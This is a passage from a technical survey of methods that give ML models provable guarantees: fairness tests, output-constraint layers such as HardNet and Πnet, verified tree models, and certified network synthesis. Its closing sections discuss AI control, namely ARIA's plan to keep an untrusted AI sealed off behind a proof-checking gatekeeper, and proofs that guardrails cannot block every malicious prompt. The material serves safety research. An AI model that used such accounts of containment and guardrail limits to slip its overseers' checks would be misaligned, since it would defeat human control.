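All these tests assume that the test records come from the same population as the people the model will later be used on. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) illustrates the risk with income predictors for US states, trained on 2014 data. Reusing them on 2018 data can widen the gap between groups while lowering accuracy. The paper derives limits on how much a gap can grow if the population changes by no more than a stated amount.

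A guarantee about the gap between two groups' approval rates still holds after any change in the groups' relative sizes, as long as the makeup of each group stays similar. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) considers a model that approves 80% of one group and 40% of another. As the second group's share of the population grows from zero to 100%, the overall approval rate falls from 80% to 40%, but the gap between the groups stays at 40 percentage points.

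Changes within the groups are more dangerous. Suppose a model approves 60% of young men, 40% of older men, 40% of young women and 60% of older women. If half of each sex is young, it approves 50% of men and 50% of women. If the share of young people rises to 80% in both groups, it approves 56% of men and 44% of women.

A Seldonian algorithm can allow for a change in the proportions of demographic groups if the developer can predict it. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes an algorithm by Giguere and colleagues in which the developer supplies the future proportions as exact values or ranges. The algorithm computes the upper bound on unfairness for those proportions and returns the model only if the bound is still within the limit.

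A model's decisions can also harm a group later, even if its predictions look fair at first. In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) use the example of a bank that wants to protect applicants' savings two years after a loan decision. The bank has data on those later savings only for decisions made by its old model. Their algorithm, ELF, weights each past outcome by the new model's probability of making the same decision, divided by the old model's. If the old model approved an applicant with probability 0.5 and the new one would do so with probability 0.8, the outcome of an approval counts 1.6 times.

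The weighted outcomes then go through a Seldonian test. ELF requires the old model to have had some chance of making every decision that the new one might make. It also assumes that the world stays the same, which is a harder condition to meet here because the bank must wait years for its data. Weber and colleagues warn that people may respond differently to a model's decisions now than they did a decade ago.

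### Conditions that cannot hold together

Even with unlimited data and a stable population, no algorithm can satisfy every definition of group fairness at once. In the résumé example, the average aptitudes of the two groups differ by 2. A user might want both the average predictions and the average errors to be about equal for the two groups. This is impossible because the difference in average predictions equals the difference in average errors plus the difference in average aptitude.

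A similar conflict arises in classification. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in group A would repay a loan, compared with 20 of 100 in group B. A bank's model approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not, in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 40 | 16 |
| Approved, would not repay | 10 | 16 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 32% |
| Share of approved applicants who would repay | 80% | 50% |

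The model makes errors at the same rates in both groups, but its approval rates differ, and so does the share of approved people who would repay. It approves 80% of people who would repay and 20% of people who would not, so if p is the share of a group who would repay, the group's approval rate is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p). When p differs between groups and error rates are equal, approval rates can be equal only if the model approves the same share of people who would repay as of people who would not, which makes it useless. In 2016 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related theorem for risk scores. Unless prediction is perfect or the groups have equal overall risk, scores can't be calibrated in each group (a score of 30% meaning a 30% risk) and also have the same average in each group, both for people with the predicted outcome and for people without it.

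A model can therefore be fair by one definition and unfair by another. Thomas and colleagues imagine a model that predicts that every man will graduate from college and is always right about women. It is correct about every student who does graduate, so it satisfies equal opportunity, a common definition of group fairness. But if half of the men drop out, its average error is 0.5 in favour of men and zero for women, so it fails a definition that requires similar average errors for both sexes.

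When the conditions conflict and the limits are tight, a Seldonian algorithm should return "No Solution Found" with high probability. It returns the same result when there is too little data, so the user has to work out whether collecting more would help.

### Moving part of the way back

Refusing a new system is acceptable if an existing one can stay in use. In simulated diabetes treatment, Thomas and colleagues' algorithm kept the current insulin rule until the data supported a better one. Across 200 trials, it never chose a rule that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, and it found improvements with three to six months of data. But refusing the whole system also rejects any part of it that would have been safe.

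*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise between the old policy and the new one, where a policy assigns a probability to each possible action. The method caps the new policy's probability for every action at β times the old policy's, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the old policy chooses three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the new one with 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. With β = 2, the capped values are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, which rescale to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The third action's probability therefore rises from 0.1 to 0.4, rather than to the new policy's 0.7.

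The method chooses β by weighting past outcomes as ELF does and estimating the average harm at each setting, allowing for the next case to be as bad as possible. It starts near the old policy and raises β, stopping before the estimate exceeds the user's limit.

This guarantee is weaker than a Seldonian one because it limits only the average harm over repeated uses of the procedure. If half of the runs produced policies with a harm of 0.02 and the other half 0.08, the average would meet a limit of 0.05. A Seldonian algorithm with α = 0.05 could not exceed its limit in half of its runs. The theorem also adds to the limit a term that depends on how much β would change if one past record were different. It assumes that the old policy is within the limit and that the situations in which the policy acts do not change. The exact weights take too long to compute, so the program approximates them.

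In a test modelled on the design of biological molecules, the share of the new policy's proposals that violated the constraints rose above 80% when the policy ran without controls. Conformal policy control kept this share near the chosen limit. With moderate limits, it also found slightly better designs, probably because it wasted fewer attempts on impossible ones. Prinster and colleagues did not test group fairness. Their method controls an average of harms from single decisions, so a developer would first have to express the gap between groups as such an average.

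## Models whose outputs cannot break a stated rule

A traffic light can't be red and green at once, and a patient's risk of developing diabetes within ten years can't be lower than the risk within five. Ordinary models often break such rules. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) describes six video models that label objects on the road, with 243 rules about which of 41 labels can go together. At every confidence threshold, at least 89% of the predictions broke a rule. In a second experiment, neural networks predicted the risk of diabetes within one year, two years and so on up to ten. For over 99% of patients, the predicted risk fell at some point as the period grew longer.

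The diabetes rule is easy to build in. If a model predicts a risk increase of zero or more for each year and adds up the increases, the total can't fall. Other rules need a more general method.

### Moving a forbidden output

Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, add a final layer to an ordinary network. The network computes a list of outputs y from an input x, and the layer moves y if it breaks a rule. For one linear rule a·y ≤ b, the layer returns

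y − (a/‖a‖²) · max(0, a·y − b).

If y obeys the rule, the maximum is 0 and y stays the same. Otherwise the layer moves y to the nearest point on the boundary. a and b may depend on x in complicated ways, so the limit can differ between inputs.

Suppose a network has two outputs and the rule is y₁ ≥ x·y₂. In the standard form this is −y₁ + x·y₂ ≤ 0, so a = (−1, x) and b = 0. For x = 1, let the network compute (3, 5). Then a·y = 2 and ‖a‖² = 2, so the layer subtracts a once and returns (4, 4).

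When a model has several rules, correcting its output to satisfy one can break another. For example, if the rules are y₁ ≤ 1 and y₂ ≤ y₁ and the output is (3, 2), lowering y₁ to 1 gives (1, 2), which breaks the second rule. HardNet therefore enforces all the rules together. It moves each quantity that is over its limit exactly to the limit and leaves the quantities in the other rules unchanged. In this example, y₁ becomes 1 and y₂ − y₁ stays at −1, so the corrected output is (1, 0).

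This requires that every input has at least one permitted output, and that no rule's coefficient vector a is a linear combination of the others. A network can therefore have at most as many rules as outputs, though each rule may set both an upper and a lower limit. The CAffNet layer of Zhao and colleagues removes this restriction on the number of rules.

HardNet does not always return the nearest permitted point, which in the last example is (1, 1). The difference can be large when two boundaries are almost parallel. Suppose the rules are y₂ ≤ 0 and y₂ ≤ 0.01·y₁, and the output is (2, 0.01). The nearest permitted point is (2, 0), only 0.01 away, but HardNet returns (1, 0) because it keeps y₂ − 0.01·y₁ at its original value of −0.01.

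### Only rule-breaking functions are lost

If a plain network already satisfies the rules, the layer never changes its output. HardNet can therefore represent every function that satisfies the rules and that the plain network can represent. But networks usually only approximate their target, and where the target is close to a limit, the approximation may cross that limit.

Min and Azizan prove that if plain networks can approximate every continuous function, then networks with the correction layer can approximate, as closely as one likes, every continuous function that obeys the rules. They assume that the inputs come from a closed and bounded region and that the left-hand sides of the rules vary continuously with the input.

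The target t obeys the rules, so if the network's output y exceeds a limit by some amount, y and t differ by at least that amount in the limited quantity. The correction therefore moves y by at most a constant times the distance between y and t. This makes the error at most K times what it was before the correction, where K depends only on the rules, so a plain network that is K times as accurate as required is enough. For a single rule, K is 1, because moving to the nearest permitted point never increases the distance to any other permitted point. For the two almost parallel boundaries, the K in the proof is about 400.

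HardNet's guarantee excludes only functions that the user declared unacceptable. The approximation theorems for Lipschitz networks guarantee less, because a Lipschitz constraint can also exclude functions that the user wants.

The theorem doesn't ensure that training finds a good network. Suppose the limit is 0.9 and the network computes 1.5. A slightly different value would still become 0.9, so the loss stays the same and its gradient is zero in that direction. In one demonstration by Min and Azizan, training on a single example got stuck this way, but a second example or larger steps freed it. They consider the problem rare when training uses batches of examples. But *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) describes how good the gradients from such layers are with noisy data as under-explored.

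### Two experiments with HardNet

Min and Azizan first trained networks to reproduce a curve on the range from −2 to 2, with a different limit on each of four parts of the range. The 50 training points covered only the middle, from −1.2 to 1.2. HardNet's mean squared error was 0.16, compared with 1.85 for a plain network and 2.36 for one trained with a penalty on violations. HardNet never broke a limit, while the other two each broke a limit by more than 3 at their worst points.

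Much of this gain comes from information in the rules. At x = 2, for example, the true value is −2, and the rule requires a value of at most −1.5. When the training points covered the whole range, the rules added little information to the data, and HardNet's error was 0.06, compared with 0.04 for the plain network.

In the other experiment, a controller steers a simulated vehicle past two obstacles. The rules limit how quickly the vehicle may approach them, and the cost combines the vehicle's distance from its goal with its control effort:

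| Controller | Cost | Largest violation | Computing time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 422 | 158 | 0.2 |
| Network with penalty | 480 | 6.9 | 0.2 |
| HardNet | 519 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Conventional safe controller | 948 | 0 | 579 |

The conventional controller follows a steering rule that ignores obstacles, departing from it only as much as safety requires. HardNet scores much lower on the control objective, where lower is better, because its training accounts for the whole route. Its score is 8% higher than that of the network with a penalty, which still breaks the rules slightly.

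### Projecting with a solver

*Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) returns the permitted output nearest to the network's original output. It allows any number of rules, provided that the permitted set is convex. There is no general formula for the nearest point, so the final layer runs an iterative solver. The solver treats each quantity that a rule limits as an additional unknown, which splits the problem between two simpler sets, one containing all values that satisfy the equations and the other containing all values within the limits. It alternates between these sets while staying close to the original output, and gradually approaches the nearest point that belongs to both.

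However early the solver stops, its result satisfies the equations exactly, apart from rounding, but it may slightly violate the inequalities. For example, suppose the network's output is 3 and the limit is 1. With one choice of settings and a start at 0, the solver reaches 1.25 after five steps and 1.02 after ten. If all rules are linear, the violation eventually shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step. Other convex rules may need ten times as many steps for ten times the precision.

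Grontas and colleagues accept violations of up to 0.001, and in their tests 50 steps kept Πnet's violations well below that. Πnet therefore guarantees the rule only to within a tolerance, whereas HardNet's formula puts the output exactly on the limit. Someone who needs a strict limit can give the solver a slightly tighter one and check each output, which takes very little computation.

They tested Πnet on optimisation problems, where the network has to find the best values for 100 or 1,000 variables under equations and limits. The table gives median times in seconds:

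| Problem | Πnet | Conventional solver |
|---|---|---|
| One convex problem, 100 variables | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| One non-convex problem, 100 variables | 0.0056 | 0.033 |
| One non-convex problem, 1,000 variables | 0.0063 | 10.2 |
| 1,024 non-convex problems, 1,000 variables | 0.28 | 10,720 |

Here "non-convex" refers to the quantity to minimise, since the permitted sets are all convex. Πnet is much faster when problems are large or numerous, but the conventional solver is about nine times faster on a single small convex problem. The projection takes longer if the left-hand sides of the rules change with each input, because the layer must prepare a new matrix for each one.

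After about eight seconds of training, Πnet's solutions to the small non-convex problems were on average 0.2% worse than the conventional solver's. When Grontas and colleagues trained a network without the projection and added it only afterwards, the solutions were 2.2% worse, and more training did not help.

Some rules don't describe a convex set. A vehicle may pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but the midpoint between the two positions is inside the obstacle. *ShardNet* (2026) handles permitted sets made up of several convex pieces with flat sides, using a classifier network as part of the projection. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to curved limits by repeatedly approximating them with straight ones. Under certain regularity conditions, this can make the violation as small as desired.

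### Predicting where the ground will move

In an earthquake, wet soil can behave like a liquid and slide towards a river bank or other drop in the ground, called a free face. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) uses data on 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. The ground moved more than 0.3 metres at 42% of them. The models predict whether a site moved more than that from its groundwater depth, its distance to the nearest free face, its slope and its peak ground acceleration, which measures how strongly the ground shook in multiples of gravity (g).

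Kumar states four specifications:

- **A:** If the groundwater is deeper than 5 metres, the model doesn't predict movement.
- **B:** Stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk.
- **C:** If the site is more than 2.5 kilometres from a free face and the shaking is below 0.35 g, the model doesn't predict movement.
- **D:** The same as C, but only for ground with a slope below 0.1%. Any model that satisfies C also satisfies D.

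Specification B is a monotonicity condition, which training software for tree-based models can enforce by construction. The XGBoost model here adds up the scores of 100 decision trees. If no tree's score falls as the shaking gets stronger, the total can't fall either. The same reasoning works for an Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which adds up one curve per input and some functions of pairs of inputs.

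The other specifications need a verifier. A tree ensemble's score is constant within each of finitely many regions, so a logic solver can always determine whether any input breaks a specification. In Kumar's simplified two-tree example, the first tree gives sites with deep groundwater a score of −0.1 or 0.05, and the second gives sites 0.2 near a free face and −0.3 elsewhere. A site with deep groundwater near a free face can therefore score 0.25. Specification A fails because a total above 0 predicts movement.

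| Model | A | B | C | D | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | violated | violated | violated | violated | 82.5 |
| XGBoost, monotone in three inputs | violated | proved | violated | violated | 69.3 |
| EBM | violated | violated | violated | violated | 80.1 |
| EBM, monotone in shaking | violated | proved | violated | violated | 70.5 |
| EBM, monotone in all four inputs | violated | proved | proved | proved | 67.2 |

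Kumar recommends a loop of training for accuracy, verifying the model, using the counterexamples to choose a fix, and verifying again. The first XGBoost model violated all four specifications. Kumar then retrained it so that its predicted risk could only rise with stronger shaking and only fall with deeper groundwater or greater distance. The retrained model was proved to satisfy B but still violated A, C and D, because these limit how high a score can be and monotonicity fixes only the direction in which it moves.

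Testing could easily have missed some of these failures. A test of 1.6 billion evenly spaced inputs found no violation of C in the original XGBoost model, but the solver found one in 0.19 seconds. The violations lie within five metres of the 2.5-kilometre line, on almost flat ground, so this failure hardly matters in practice.

Counterexamples don't show how serious a failure is, because the solver returns any input that breaks the specification, not necessarily the worst one. Its first counterexample to A for the original XGBoost model had a predicted probability of 52%, but Kumar discusses another with 91%. For the EBM that is monotone in all four inputs, Kumar calls the violation of A thin because the counterexample is at 50.3%, but other inputs may violate A by much more. If the score never falls with stronger shaking, a steeper slope or a shorter distance, the worst case has the strongest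 shaking and the steepest slope right beside a free face, but the counterexample has moderate shaking and a moderate slope.

### The price of monotonicity

The accuracy losses are large. A model that always predicted "no movement" would satisfy all four specifications and be right at about 58% of sites, nine points below the most constrained EBM. None of the 33 models was both more than 80% accurate and fully monotonic in shaking.

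But monotone training is poorly suited to A, C and D, which only require the score to be at most 0 for certain inputs. With a single output and a = 1, HardNet's formula becomes min(score, limit), so capping the score at 0 for those inputs would guarantee all three. Capping would also preserve B in a model that already satisfies it, because stronger shaking can remove a cap but never add one. C and D would probably reduce accuracy negligibly, since only four training sites fall under C and the ground moved at none of them. The loss from A would depend on how many sites with deep groundwater moved. Kumar mentions capping as a promising extension but did not try it.

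Enforcing specification B would still reduce accuracy substantially. Enforcing it alone lowered the EBM's accuracy by 9.6 points, even though it is a basic expectation of soil physics. The test sites come from the same earthquake as the training sites, and shaking varies from place to place, so the models may have used shaking partly to identify neighbourhoods with particular soils. If so, some of the lost accuracy would not have carried over to another earthquake anyway. Testing this would require data from a second earthquake.

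### Obedient but wrong

An output can obey every rule and still be wrong. A model that labels a red light only as green satisfies the rule that a light has only one colour. Kumar describes the four specifications as necessary but not sufficient, and notes that a proof about the model doesn't show that it predicts real ground movement correctly.

A developer must also be able to write the rule in terms of the model's inputs and outputs. Groundwater depth is one of Kumar's inputs, so specification A is easy to state. A rule about pedestrians is much harder to state for a model whose inputs are pixels.

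Rules about physical behaviour first have to be turned into limits on the model's outputs. In the obstacle experiment, Min and Azizan could turn "don't hit the obstacle" into limits on the steering commands because they knew the vehicle's equations of motion. Bae, Roh and Choi (2025), in *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems*, apply HardNet's layer to machines whose equations are unknown. They train a model of the machine together with a program that estimates the machine's state from sensor readings. The layer enforces a condition that makes errors in the estimate shrink towards zero, but the condition refers to the learned model. To extend the result to the real machine, they have to assume that the learned model is accurate enough.

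The rule itself may also be false. Kumar chose the 5-metre threshold for Christchurch and warns that engineers elsewhere should set their own. If the ground at another site can move with groundwater at 5.5 metres, a model built to satisfy specification A will never predict that movement. Sometimes the labels are wrong instead. Giunchiglia and colleagues note that some labels in the road dataset break the rules, for example by marking a vehicle as both approaching and moving away.

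## Networks synthesised from a written specification

Kumar used the verifier's counterexamples to choose each fix by hand. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, which Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues introduced for ordinary programs in 2006, automates this process. For neural networks, the method trains a network and then runs a verifier to search for an input that violates the specification. If the verifier finds one, the method adds a corrected version to the training data and trains again. It stops when the verifier proves that no violation exists.

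Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin (2024), in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, built such a loop at the University of Padova. Their small example is a network that computes

2 − max(0, 2x + 8) + 5 · max(0, −3x − 7),

with the rule that the output must be at most 0 whenever x is at most 0. The verifier finds that x = −3 gives 10. A second solver then looks for the permitted output closest to 10, which is 0, and the loop adds the pair (−3, 0) to the training data. Choosing the closest permitted output keeps the new data as similar as possible to what the network had learned. The loop also adds randomly altered copies of the pair that still obey the rule, then trains a new network from random weights.

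### Manners for a robot

Zavatteri and colleagues tested the loop on a dataset about a household robot. The network receives 28 numbers that describe a scene, such as the distance to the closest child and whether music is playing. It returns a score for how appropriate each of eight actions would be. The dataset has 11,050 scenes, with scores averaged from human judgements. They imposed two rules, one at a time:

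- **Child rule:** If a child is within 0.6 metres, no action scores lower than mopping the floor.
- **Person-and-animal rule:** Mopping within 0.6 metres of a person never scores higher than mopping within 0.6 metres of an animal.

The second rule compares two scenes, so the verifier has to analyse two copies of the network at once, as it does for individual fairness. For each rule, they tried five networks with 54 to 100 hidden units and trained each at three learning rates. All 30 runs ended with a certified network:

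| Rule | Rounds | Total time | Test loss before | Test loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 16 to 65 | 14 minutes to 2.5 hours | 0.059 to 0.066 | 0.061 to 0.067 |
| Person and animal | 2 to 136 | 43 seconds to 14.3 hours | 0.059 to 0.063 | 0.066 to 0.161 |

The loss is the mean squared error on a scale from 0 to 1. A loss of 0.06 corresponds to a typical error of about one point on the original five-point scale, and a loss of 0.161 to about 1.6 points.

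Zavatteri and colleagues conclude that certifying the child rule has little effect on the loss. But 12 of the 15 final losses for this rule are 0.066 or 0.067, whatever the size of the network. This may be because many of the certified networks return the same scores for every scene, like the constant classifier in the opening section. Such a network satisfies both rules if mopping scores lowest, and would have about the same loss each time. The paper does not report the loss of a constant answer, which would help to test this explanation.

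The person-and-animal rule makes this outcome more likely because it is stricter than it looks. If the robot is close to both a person and an animal in each of two scenes, the rule requires each scene's mopping score to be at most the other's, so the scores must be equal. A certified network therefore has to give mopping the same score in every such scene, even if a child is nearby in only one of them, which probably nobody intended. With the highest learning rate, all five networks ended with a loss of 0.066 under this rule.

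Training usually took most of the time, since every round starts again from random weights. Verification mostly took seconds, but for one network with 100 hidden units it took 96 minutes in total. Both take longer for larger networks. Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, consider repeated retraining to require too much computation to be practical for modern networks. A layer like HardNet's could have enforced the child rule without retraining, because that rule limits the outputs for one scene at a time.

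### Whether the loop ends

If the loop ends, the verifier has proved that the rule holds for every input in the permitted range, rounding errors aside. But each round supplies at most 50 counterexamples, and there are infinitely many possible inputs. Zavatteri and colleagues acknowledge that the loop may run forever even when a suitable function exists.

Zavatteri and colleagues argue that the loop ends with high probability, because some large enough ReLU network satisfies the rule and learning theory shows that a finite number of examples is enough to learn it. This argument has a gap, because such results only bound the share of inputs on which a network is wrong. That share can be tiny without being zero, and a verifier will find a violation in even the smallest region. The results also assume that the examples come from a fixed distribution, whereas here a solver picks new ones in response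 to each network. Zavatteri and colleagues expect that the loop is certain to end for some types of rule, but leave the proof to later work. A developer therefore has to limit the number of rounds and accept that the procedure may return nothing, like a Seldonian algorithm that finds no solution.

### Compiling rules without data

A developer can skip training if the specification determines every output. Katz and colleagues, for example, built a network from a logic puzzle. It has units for "not" and "or", and another ReLU can compute "a and b" as max(0, a + b − 1). Given inputs of 0 or 1, each unit outputs the correct answer, also as 0 or 1. Connecting the units in the order of a logical formula therefore gives a network that computes the formula correctly for all such inputs. Its size grows in proportion to the formula, and it needs no training data or verifier.

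A ReLU network can only approximate a condition on a numerical input, such as "the groundwater is deeper than 5 metres". The condition switches abruptly from false to true, but the network's output changes continuously, so the network has to replace the switch with a steep ramp. In a narrow band around 5 metres, its output lies between 0 and 1.

The main limitation is that the network encodes only what its designer wrote down. Leino and colleagues note that safety specifications often rule out some outputs without determining the right one. For example, the ACAS Xu rule about an aircraft directly ahead forbids only "clear of conflict", so the network has to learn from examples which of the other four advisories to give. When a specification does determine every output, an ordinary program can do the same job.

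### Reordering the scores

Leino and colleagues keep the trained network and add a layer that rearranges its scores when their order breaks a rule. For example, the ACAS Xu rule that 35 networks broke requires that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Suppose the five advisories score 100, 900, 300, 140 and 500, where higher is better and the first is "clear of conflict". The layer finds a comparison that would satisfy the rule, such as "the first score is above the third", and rearranges the scores to 300, 900, 140, 100 and 500. The second advisory still has the best score, so the aircraft does the same as before.

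To find a permitted order, the layer treats each required comparison as an arrow from the higher score to the lower one. A set of comparisons is consistent unless its arrows form a cycle. The layer first checks the sets that allow the network's highest-scoring answer to stay on top, so it changes that answer only if no permitted order keeps it there. If the correct answer is always permitted, the layer never turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

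Nine of the ten ACAS Xu properties concern only the order of the scores. Of the networks tested, 36 had violated at least one of these properties, and the layer made all of them safe without changing the winning advisory on any test point. Another method, which changes the training algorithm, also made all 36 safe, but its networks agreed with the originals on only 94.4% of test points. In three standard benchmarks, the layer added between 0.26 and 0.82 milliseconds per prediction. The added time does not depend on the size of the network, so the method also works for networks that are far too large to verify.

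The trade-off is that the layer can't enforce many kinds of rule. It can't enforce robustness or the person-and-animal rule, because these compare the outputs for different inputs. If rules contradict each other at some input, the layer gives no answer. The time needed can also grow quickly when many rules apply at once, since even ten rules with four alternatives each can be combined in about a million ways.

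Repair methods correct a network only where someone has found a fault. In *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024) start with images for which an attack has succeeded. For the box around each image, they train a small extra network, called a patch, and add its output to the original network's whenever an input falls inside that box. They compute the loss from a verifier's bounds, as in certified training. Once the loss reaches zero, they prove that the label holds throughout the box.

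Some earlier methods checked every corner of the region, which is infeasible for images because the box around a CIFAR-10 photograph has 2³⁰⁷² corners. Chi and colleagues report proofs for every box they set out to repair on several image datasets. If training fails, however, their program returns a patched network without a guarantee. It also assigns patches outside the chosen boxes by a heuristic, so it guarantees nothing there.

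### Small trees in place of networks

Demirović (2025), in *Transparent AI by Design*, proposes replacing the network with a model that people can read. Demirović counts a decision tree as readable if each input goes through at most about four yes-or-no tests. A tree with four tests per input has at most 16 end points, so a developer can check many rules by going through the end points one by one. Kumar needed a solver because a model that adds up the outputs of 100 trees has far too many combinations of end points to check this way.

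Most programs build a tree greedily, choosing the question that looks best at each point, and may miss better trees. Demirović's search finds the tree with the fewest errors on the training data among all trees of a given depth. Let T(D, d) be the smallest possible number of errors on dataset D with at most d questions. For d = 0, the tree gives everyone the more common label, so T is the size of the smaller class. Otherwise

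T(D, d) = min over questions f of [T(D_yes, d − 1) + T(D_no, d − 1)],

where D_yes and D_no are the records for which the answer to f is yes or no. The search can solve the two branches separately, which saves an enormous amount of work. With 100 possible questions, there are 10¹⁴ ways to fill the seven positions of a full tree of depth three, but the formula needs only 200³, or eight million, counts. Shortcuts reduce this further. The general problem is NP-hard, but according to Demirović, datasets that took hours a few years ago now take seconds.

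One example task is to predict whether a mutation in a human protein promotes cancer. Researchers had trained a complex combination of decision trees for this and found ordinary single trees unsatisfactory. The search found a single tree with only three questions whose F1 score was around 93%, about the same as the combination's. The F1 score combines the share of cancer-promoting mutations a model identifies with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

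The search can also exclude every tree that breaks a stated limit, such as a maximum gap between groups. But it applies this limit to the training data, and Demirović has observed that a tree that is fair on the training data may be less fair on new data, so a statistical test like those in the section on group fairness would still be necessary. Small trees work well on tables with meaningful columns, but are less suitable for images and for controlling machines whose behaviour depends on many variables at once.

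### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending this way of working to advanced AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their framework has three parts:

- a **world model**, a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world;
- a **safety specification**, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a **verifier**, which checks a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

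In Wing's notation, the specification is P and the world model belongs to D, the assumptions under which the proof holds.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since mid-2024 through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple, who directed the programme at first but has since left, described its approach in *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. An untrusted AI works inside a sealed environment, where it produces software and a proof that the software meets certain criteria. Only the software, which may include small neural networks that each perform one task, leaves this environment. The proof covers the software, and the programme does not try to prove that the AI itself is safe.

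The programme's original plan included a "gatekeeper" AI for uses such as energy networks and clinical trials, and a machine-learning team to develop the necessary abilities. ARIA cancelled the selection of that team in November 2025. Dalrymple said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the agency would probably have chosen nobody, because it expected many of these abilities to appear soon in commercial models.

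The £18 million set aside for this work went to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. In the programme's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann (2026) writes that the programme also changed direction because international agreement on deploying powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

In late 2026 the programme was still recruiting teams to build security-critical software whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions" (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*). Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists funding of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team and a deadline of 31 October for the latest batch of proposals. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

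Recent results support the idea that AI can produce such proofs. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. These proofs concern ordinary code, though, and Ammann expects systems that contain neural networks to be harder. A direct proof that a network keeps a power grid stable may be infeasible.

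Ammann therefore suggests training a second function to serve as the certificate. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling as the system runs, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. If such a quantity exists, the system must settle down. Finding one can be very hard, but checking a candidate is much easier, so an untrusted AI can search for one and a small trusted program can check it.

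### Specifying pedestrians and harm

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that nobody can write down the most important specifications. There is no formula for which pixels show a pedestrian, and defining which consequences count as harm is even harder.

In *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead of the network. For a car with automatic emergency braking, the requirement could be that the car always keeps a minimum distance from other objects. This involves only positions and speeds, so nobody has to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Engineers can then work out how reliable the network must be for the car to meet the requirement.

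This makes the requirement easy to state but moves much of the difficulty to the world model, which the proof now needs to describe how road scenes turn into camera images and how often the network misses an object in them. For braking, engineers can at least estimate the error rate from recorded drives, which gives a statistical guarantee for similar roads.

Harm is harder to specify than distance because no instrument measures it. Ammann proposes specifications such as an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would happen if the system did nothing. Someone still has to decide which outcomes are harmful and how much risk is acceptable, and the programme funds research on how the people affected could help decide.

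Ammann also accepts that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must examine carefully. The person-and-animal rule shows how hard this can be, because even though it is only one sentence long, it requires something its writers probably did not want.

### A proof about guardrails

In June 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, announced a mathematical proof that no fixed set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every malicious prompt. NIST concluded that developers should give up the "one and done" approach to security. If the proof ruled out permanent guarantees in general, it would affect every method described so far.

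*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts its proof from an argument by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. The proof concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". Suppose a checker could prove such a statement for some forbidden prompt. A short program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until it found such a proof, and output the prompt concerned. The program must contain the number n, but this takes only about log₂ n bits, so for large n the program is much shorter than n bits. It would therefore output a prompt that has been proved too complex for any program that short to output, which is a contradiction. The checker can therefore never prove such a statement for large n, although such statements are true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

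Vassilev's conclusion that some malicious prompts will evade any policy does not follow from the theorem. The unprovable statement is about how far a prompt can be compressed, not whether the policy forbids it. If a policy forbids exactly those prompts that contain the word "bomb", a simple filter can enforce it perfectly on infinitely many prompts. The theorem applies to this filter too, since the filter can't prove how compressible the prompts are, but it still blocks every forbidden prompt.

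Real policies are harder to enforce because they concern meaning, such as whether a request would help someone build a weapon. This is the specification problem, and Gödel's theorem is not needed to explain it. NIST advises continuing to search for new attacks, updating the guardrails and preparing for failures. This is sensible for chatbots, but the many successful attacks on them support it better than the theorem does. The proof does not affect a guarantee about a precise property of a fixed model, such as an output limit enforced by HardNet.

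Pérez-Acle (2026) proves in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that no system of checkable proofs can certify every safe program without also certifying an unsafe one. This limit is more relevant to ARIA's plan because it applies to a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI and decides which of them may run. For example, a program might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and do something forbidden if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so certifying it means proving the conjecture.

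This limit depends on programs that may run forever. An ordinary feedforward network performs a fixed number of operations, so a complete, though possibly slow, verifier can exist for it. The limit also allows a checker that accepts only programs with a valid safety proof. This excludes every unsafe program, but also some safe ones. Simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that the hard cases are rare unless someone deliberately constructs them.

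## Several guarantees in one model

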